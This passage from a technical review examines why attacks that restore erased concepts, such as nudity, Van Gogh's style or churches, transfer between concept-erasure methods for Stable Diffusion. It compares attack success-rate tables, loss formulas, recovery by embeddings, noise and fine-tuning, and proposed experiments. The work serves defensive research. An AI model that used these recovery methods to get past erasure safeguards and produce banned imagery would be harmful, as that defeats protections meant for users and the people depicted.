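| SalUn | 1.41% | 7.04% | 58.45% |
| AdvUnlearn | 7.70% | 84.51% | 93.66% |

SalUn is a fine-tuning method that changes only the weights most relevant to the concept. The shared language model did well on ESD and AdvUnlearn, but on UCE and SalUn it did much worse than separate training. The researchers apparently tested it on the same pictures and prompts they used to train it, so its success doesn't show how well it would do on new requests, even for the same erased model.

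Some of the published prompts also work fairly simply. Several of the Van Gogh examples still include his full name and add typical subjects from his paintings. Some of the nudity examples turn an indirect request into an explicit one. Such prompts might well transfer to a model that has only partly erased the concept, as might any clearer description of it.

A transfer test would need little extra work. Researchers could train the language model on ESD, freeze it, and test its prompts on UCE, giving the original prompts the same number of attempts. AdvUnlearn would be an especially useful target because prompts from other erased models rarely restored nudity on it in earlier tests, although ReLAPSe's white-box rates show that many typed prompts can.

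## Explanations of the shared vulnerability

Four hypotheses could explain why an input found on one erased model works on another. More than one may be true, but they make different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Shared encoder: most erased models keep the original text encoder and vocabulary | Transfer should fall if the target has a different or retrained encoder |
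| Missed associations: erasure targets the concept's name and misses other text that evokes it | Erasing a wider range of inputs should reduce transfer, wherever in the model the erasure happens |
| Surviving ability: the denoising network can still draw the concept | The concept should also come back by routes that involve no text |
| General fragility: many kinds of disturbance undo erasure | Unrelated text should work about as well as transferred inputs, and the choice of source model should matter little |

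A prompt can recover an erased concept only if the model can still generate it, so the other explanations all depend on this surviving ability. But that ability doesn't explain why the same prompt works on two models, since each might need a different one.

### Erasure in the text encoder

Changing the encoder is one way to test the shared-encoder explanation. AdvUnlearn changes the encoder, and prompts from other erased models rarely worked on it. But its training also included adversarial prompts, so either change could explain the low transfer rate.

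Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, help to separate the two. Their method, S-GRACE, retrains the CLIP text encoder of Stable Diffusion v1.4 and leaves the U-Net alone. It alternates between finding embeddings that still evoke the concept and erasing them. The search for an embedding $v$ minimises

$$\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,v)\|^2+\lambda\,[1-\text{sim}(T(c),T(v))],$$

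where $T$ is the original encoder, $c$ is the concept's name and sim is cosine similarity. The first term is the familiar noise-prediction error. The second keeps the embedding's meaning close to that of the name. The erasure step then trains a new encoder $T_\theta$ to minimise

$$[1+\text{sim}(T(c),T_\theta(v))]+\alpha\,[1-\text{sim}(T(v),T_\theta(v))].$$

This pushes the new encoding of $v$ away from the concept but keeps it fairly close to the old encoding, so that it still means something. Another term keeps the encodings of harmless related prompts from changing.

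Without that further term, the best new encoding points along $\alpha a-t$, where $t$ and $a$ are the original encodings of the name and of $v$, both scaled to length 1. With $\alpha=1.2$, its similarity to $t$ is −0.28 if $a$ and $t$ started with a similarity of 0.6, but 0.35 if they started at 0.95. Embeddings that nearly duplicate the name are therefore harder to erase in this way, which may be why the defence got weaker when Yin and colleagues raised $\lambda$.

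The table gives success rates for UnlearnDiffAtk when it searches on each target. Yin and colleagues measured some of these rates and took others from earlier papers.

| Method | Where it erases | Nudity | Van Gogh | Church |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | U-Net | 80.00% | 36% | 68% |
| RECE | Cross-attention in the U-Net | 65.49% | 64% | 54% |
| R.A.C.E. | U-Net | 47.00% | 4% | 38% |
| Receler | U-Net | 42.25% | 0% | 6% |
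| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.13% | 2% | 6% |
| S-GRACE | Text encoder | 12.68% | 0% | 4% |

R.A.C.E. and Receler also search for recovery inputs during erasure, but they leave the text encoder unchanged. Receler still did about as well as the two encoder methods on Van Gogh and churches, so a model can resist this attack with an unchanged encoder. The encoder methods did clearly better on nudity.

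An ablation of S-GRACE gives stronger evidence that the location of the edit matters less than it seems. When Yin and colleagues removed the similarity term from the search, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate for nudity rose from 12.68% to 73.94%. The method still retrained the same encoder, but on worse examples of what to erase. This result fits the missed-associations explanation better than the shared-encoder one.

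Some low success rates reflect damage to the model. Without the term that keeps $v$ near its old encoding, or without the one that protects harmless prompts, S-GRACE's rate fell to 0%, but the score for how well images match their prompts also fell, from 29.44 to about 16, so the model had lost most of its ability to follow any prompt.

Better search methods also find more prompts that restore an erased concept. UnlearnDiffAtk restored Van Gogh's style on AdvUnlearn for only 2% of prompts, but a search that improves a prompt one token at a time has reached 33.0%, and embeddings restore the style far more often. S-GRACE likewise remains vulnerable to the textual inversion attack from the New York University team. Retraining the encoder evidently blocks many typed prompts, but the encoder can still produce the vectors that the U-Net needs to generate the erased concept.

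The U-Net in these models has not undergone erasure, so it can still draw the concept. The same is true when someone moves an erased encoder to another model. With S-GRACE's encoder, the attack success rate was 22.70% on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 43.97% on DreamShaper, a community-made variant. To succeed reliably, an attack therefore needs both a U-Net that can draw the concept and text that reaches it in a usable form. Since both models used the same encoder, the gap between them must come from something else, perhaps because DreamShaper generates nudity more readily.

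### Associations beyond the concept's name

ESD, UCE and CA all use the concept's name to specify what to erase, so they could easily miss the same related text. SubAttack's embeddings for churches give some support to this explanation, because they put high weights on words such as "abbey" and "kirk". Han and colleagues also suggest that erasure mostly disables vectors near the name, which would fit this explanation, although their cluster plot didn't measure it.

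Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearn in Context*, tested how much an encoded prompt can change before the model stops generating the concept it names. (This is not the team behind the 2023 textual inversion attack.) They added random noise to the encoded prompt for a photo of a church and generated images with the unerased model. A classifier's first guess was "church" for 86% of images without noise, 75% at a noise ratio of 0.3, 38% at 0.5 and 1% at 0.8. A concept therefore occupies a region of the encoder's output space, and training on a single point may leave much of that region unchanged. The test used random noise around "church" rather than other words for a church, so it covers only the nearest part of what erasure might miss.

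The team also tried erasing more of the region. Ordinary fine-tuning might train a model to treat "Henry Cavill" as a neutral anchor. Their version puts the same context $c$ on both sides, for example by pairing "Henry Cavill waving" with the anchor plus "waving":

$$\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(c+c_e)-\epsilon_\theta(c+c_a)\|^2.$$

Here $c_e$ is the name to erase, $c_a$ is the anchor, $\theta$ is the original model and $\theta'$ is the one in training. Since the context appears on both sides, training does not teach the model to erase the waving. When Pham and colleagues added contexts to AP, a fine-tuning method, its score for how much of the concept remained under a noise-based attack fell from 39.63 to 14.94.

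This is good evidence that coverage matters, because the method and model were otherwise the same, but it doesn't test transfer. Wider training might also make a model more robust in general, which would fit the fragility explanation. Trying prompts from ESD on AP with and without the added contexts, alongside random strings of the same length, would help distinguish the coverage and fragility explanations.

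Erasure can miss even a deliberately planted association. *Erased but Not Forgotten* linked an unusual trigger word to a concept before erasure, and the trigger could still bring the concept back afterwards.

Broad concepts should be harder to cover, since more text evokes them. S-GRACE's results fit this prediction. Compared with ordinary prompts, UnlearnDiffAtk raised how often the erased concept was detected by 11 points for nudity, 31 for violence and 61 for illegal activity. Yin and colleagues also attribute the difficulty with violence and illegal activity to their more complex meaning. But they scored these two concepts with Q16 rather than NudeNet, and Q16's broad criterion for harmful images may be easier to meet.

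### What the denoiser can still draw

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) distinguishes between avoiding a concept and destroying it. An avoidance method redirects the influence of the text, so the concept may still appear in other contexts. A destruction method makes the model less likely to generate the concept under any circumstances, but may also damage related concepts. The paper calls avoidance methods "guidance-based" and counts some methods that change weights among them, so it uses the term more broadly than it is used for SLD.

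The difference is easy to see in the formula for the probability of an image $x$ given a prompt $c$:

$$\log p(x\mid c)=\log p(x)+\log p(c\mid x)-\log p(c).$$

Avoidance lowers $p(c\mid x)$, the match between the image and the concept's name, so other text can still produce the concept. Destruction lowers $p(x)$ for images of the concept, which makes them less likely whatever the prompt is. If a method only avoids the concept, the concept should reappear when the prompt doesn't mention it.

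Weng and colleagues tested this with starting noise as well as embeddings. They took a picture of an object, ran the sampling process backwards to get noise, and generated a new image from that noise. When they used the erased model for both steps with an empty prompt, the object reappeared more than 90% of the time for erasure methods without adversarial training. This is weak evidence, since the noise can retain much of the original picture.

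Weng and colleagues' test with noise from an unerased model is more informative because the erased model has to start from noise it didn't produce. With an empty prompt, they still found the object more than half the time for most classes. When the prompt named the object, the image often showed something quite different. Naming the object thus seems to trigger the suppression, as one would expect if the denoiser can still draw the object and erasure mostly targets its name. But the noise also carries information about the original picture. Researchers could see how much by repeating the test on a model that had never learned the object.

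Rusanovsky and colleagues took a similar approach with nine erasure methods and six concepts. They found that several distinct starting noises can lead to the same picture, and concluded that information about the concept persists. But this finding could weaken their case, because if many noises lead to one picture, the search for a starting noise is very flexible and might work nearly as well for a picture of something the model had never learned.

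In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) instead changed the weights, briefly fine-tuning models from which UCE or ESD had erased concepts. They report that the concepts often returned with substantial visual fidelity. One of their two attacks uses DreamBooth, which teaches a model to connect a rare word with a few example pictures. As with textual inversion, the pictures might themselves teach the concept, and DreamBooth can change the network as well as its input.

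The second attack reverses ESD. It trains the model, when given the concept's name $c$, towards the target

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c^*)+\gamma\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t)],$$

where $c^*$ is a broader description, such as "a photo of a building" when the concept is a church. ESD subtracts the difference in brackets and this attack adds it. If the erased model supplies these predictions, any church that returns must come from something the model kept. If the original model supplies them, the training just copies churches back from an intact model. The paper writes the erased model's weights as $\theta'$ but uses $\theta$ in the target, which leaves the source of the predictions unclear.

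Liu and Zhang also propose a formal criterion under which a concept is not truly removed if a small change to the weights and the prompt gives it a probability above zero. This is too strict to be useful, because a diffusion model gives almost every image some tiny probability. The amount of training needed to restore the concept would be a better measure. If an erased model relearns churches much faster than a similar model trained without images of churches, it must have kept something useful.

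Together, these experiments make it likely that ESD and UCE leave much of the denoiser's ability intact. Both start from the same network, so they probably leave much of the same ability intact. That could help explain why an embedding learned on one can work on the other, but it doesn't predict which typed prompts will transfer.

### Fragility and the choice of source

The best evidence for general fragility is the 2023 random-text control, in which arbitrary text often restored nudity on ESD. Working embeddings also seem easy to find. Searches can find one near almost any starting point, and SubAttack's repeated searches on the same ESD model mostly ended in different directions, with some overlap.

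A large supply of working embeddings doesn't explain transfer on its own. Suppose a tenth of all embeddings work on model A and, independently, a tenth work on model B. An embedding found by searching on A then has only a 10% chance of working on B, the same as one picked at random. Transfer well above the rate for random embeddings requires the two groups to overlap more than they would by chance.

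Success depends on the source model as well as the target, so the target's fragility cannot be the whole explanation. In the matrix from Han and colleagues, dog prompts from FMN transferred poorly to the other models, while some from UCE and ESD transferred well. The source mattered even more for Obama embeddings tested on UCE. All these inputs disturbed the target, but only some restored the erased concept.

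The results for cars fit the fragility explanation better, since prompts from FMN worked on ESD more often than ESD's own prompts did. Fragility probably explains much of the transfer to ESD in some tests, but not the results across the whole matrix.

### Guidance-based erasure

Guidance-based erasure changes no weights, so the denoiser can still draw the concept. The text encoder is also unchanged, and SLD uses it to encode both the user's prompt and the safety text. These facts make it possible for recovery prompts to transfer from a fine-tuned model, but they don't explain why guidance fails to stop them.

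For some methods, missed associations are the obvious reason. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) stores several text prototypes of an unwanted concept and compares each new prompt with them. It picks the most similar prototype $p_k$ and uses it as a negative prompt, but only if

$$\cos\big(\mathcal{E}(c),\mathcal{E}(p_k)\big)\ge\tau,$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ produces the text embeddings and $\tau$ is a threshold. Below the threshold, the method applies no negative guidance, and the user gets the ordinary model. With a threshold of 0.7, a prompt with a similarity of 0.69 would meet no resistance at all. A recovery prompt from ESD could pass in this way if it evoked nudity without resembling any of the prototypes, even though nobody had searched for a weakness in the guidance.

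SLD depends less on wording. It computes its safety correction from the current latent, so it can steer the image away from nudity even if the prompt contains no related words. SLD-Max's failures are therefore more likely to come from a correction that is too weak or too spread out than from a missed association. SLD-Max also failed more often than ESD in the P4D experiments that shuffled the words of blocked prompts. A prompt that transfers from ESD to SLD-Max may succeed for different reasons on the two models.

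### Why transfer is uneven

A simple example explains much of the asymmetry. Suppose ten inputs produce a concept on the original Stable Diffusion. Erased model A blocks the first eight, and erased model B blocks the first three. A search on A can find only the last two, both of which also work on B. A search on B can find any of the last seven, but only two of them work on A. Prompts found on the more thoroughly erased model are therefore more likely to transfer to the other model than the reverse.

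The original model is the extreme case because it blocks nothing. This would explain why embeddings transfer much more easily from erased models to the original than from the original to erased models. Nudity embeddings in the Han matrix followed the same pattern, with UCE as model A.

The inputs that one method blocks are not always a subset of those another blocks. For example, Obama embeddings failed to transfer between FMN and UCE in either direction. Different methods may miss different associations, which can explain these failures. A shared encoder can't explain them, because the two models share it equally in both directions.

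### What the transfer studies covered

Most of the evidence comes from closely related versions of Stable Diffusion.

| Study | Erasure methods | Stable Diffusion versions | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues, 2023 | Fine-tuning and guidance as sources; unerased target | v1.4 | Embeddings |
| Zhang and colleagues | Fine-tuning; unerased targets | v1.4, v2.0, v2.1 | Prompts |
| Chin and colleagues, P4D | Fine-tuning and guidance; unerased targets | v1.4, v2.0, SDXL | Prompts |
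| Chin and colleagues, later matrix | Fine-tuning, guidance and text encoder | v1 series | Prompts |
| Han and colleagues | Fine-tuning and closed-form | v1.4 | Prompts and embeddings |
| Chen and colleagues, SubAttack | Fine-tuning and closed-form; unerased target | v1.4 | Prompts and embeddings |
| Weng and colleagues | Unerased source; fine-tuning and closed-form targets | v1 series | Embeddings and starting noise |
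| Replays by Gong, Meng, Sun, Li and their colleagues | All three kinds as targets | v1.4, v1.5, v2.1 | Prompts |

None of these studies tested prompts found on a closed-form model on a guidance-based one, or the reverse. They also varied the text encoder very little. P4D's success on a v2.0 model is evidence against a narrow version of the shared-encoder explanation, that prompts work only through quirks of one encoder. But the encoders of v1.4 and v2.0 use the same vocabulary, and the size of the gain is unknown.

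Tests on newer generators haven't settled why erasure methods share this vulnerability. Yin and colleagues applied S-GRACE to SDXL and reduced the nudity rate from 11.33% to 5.42%, while ESD reduced it only to 10.27%. Those rates are for ordinary prompts, so they don't measure transfer. GenBreak's tests on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium don't measure transfer between erased models, because its source models weren't erased.

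The closest result on a newer architecture concerns HiRM, a defence that Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) introduced in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*. HiRM also works in the CLIP text encoder. Earlier studies had traced visual attributes to the encoder's first block, while its later blocks combine them into a full meaning. HiRM therefore changes weights only in the first block, but chooses those changes for their effect on the last block's output. To erase a style, for example, it might make that output match the output for "painting".

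Training the first block on its own output had worked badly. It reduced the share of inappropriate images on a set of risky prompts from 24.81% to 0.75%, but it also lowered a score for how well images match their prompts from 0.310 to 0.187. The first block apparently handles features that many concepts share, so crude changes to it also damage images of concepts that were not meant to be erased.

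Lee and colleagues report that HiRM's encoder transfers to Flux, a newer generator from Black Forest Labs, without further training. This is possible because Flux uses the same CLIP encoder as Stable Diffusion v1.4, alongside a second text encoder called T5. If a recovery prompt worked on both models, CLIP could therefore still be the reason. Lee and colleagues also found that adding HiRM's encoder to erasure in the denoiser makes the erasure more robust, as one would expect if each blocks some inputs that the other misses.

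Stable Diffusion 3 would allow a better test because it combines two CLIP encoders with T5 and can run without some of them. Researchers could erase a concept from its denoiser, then try recovery prompts from an erased v1.4 model with only the CLIP encoders and again with only T5. With the same denoiser in both runs, any difference in transfer gain would come from the encoders. Losing the gain with T5 would favour the shared-encoder explanation, but if the gain remained, the prompts would have to work through meanings that both kinds of encoder represent. Each run would need its own no-attack rate and random-text control, since T5 splits text into different tokens and images may match prompts less closely when it is used alone.
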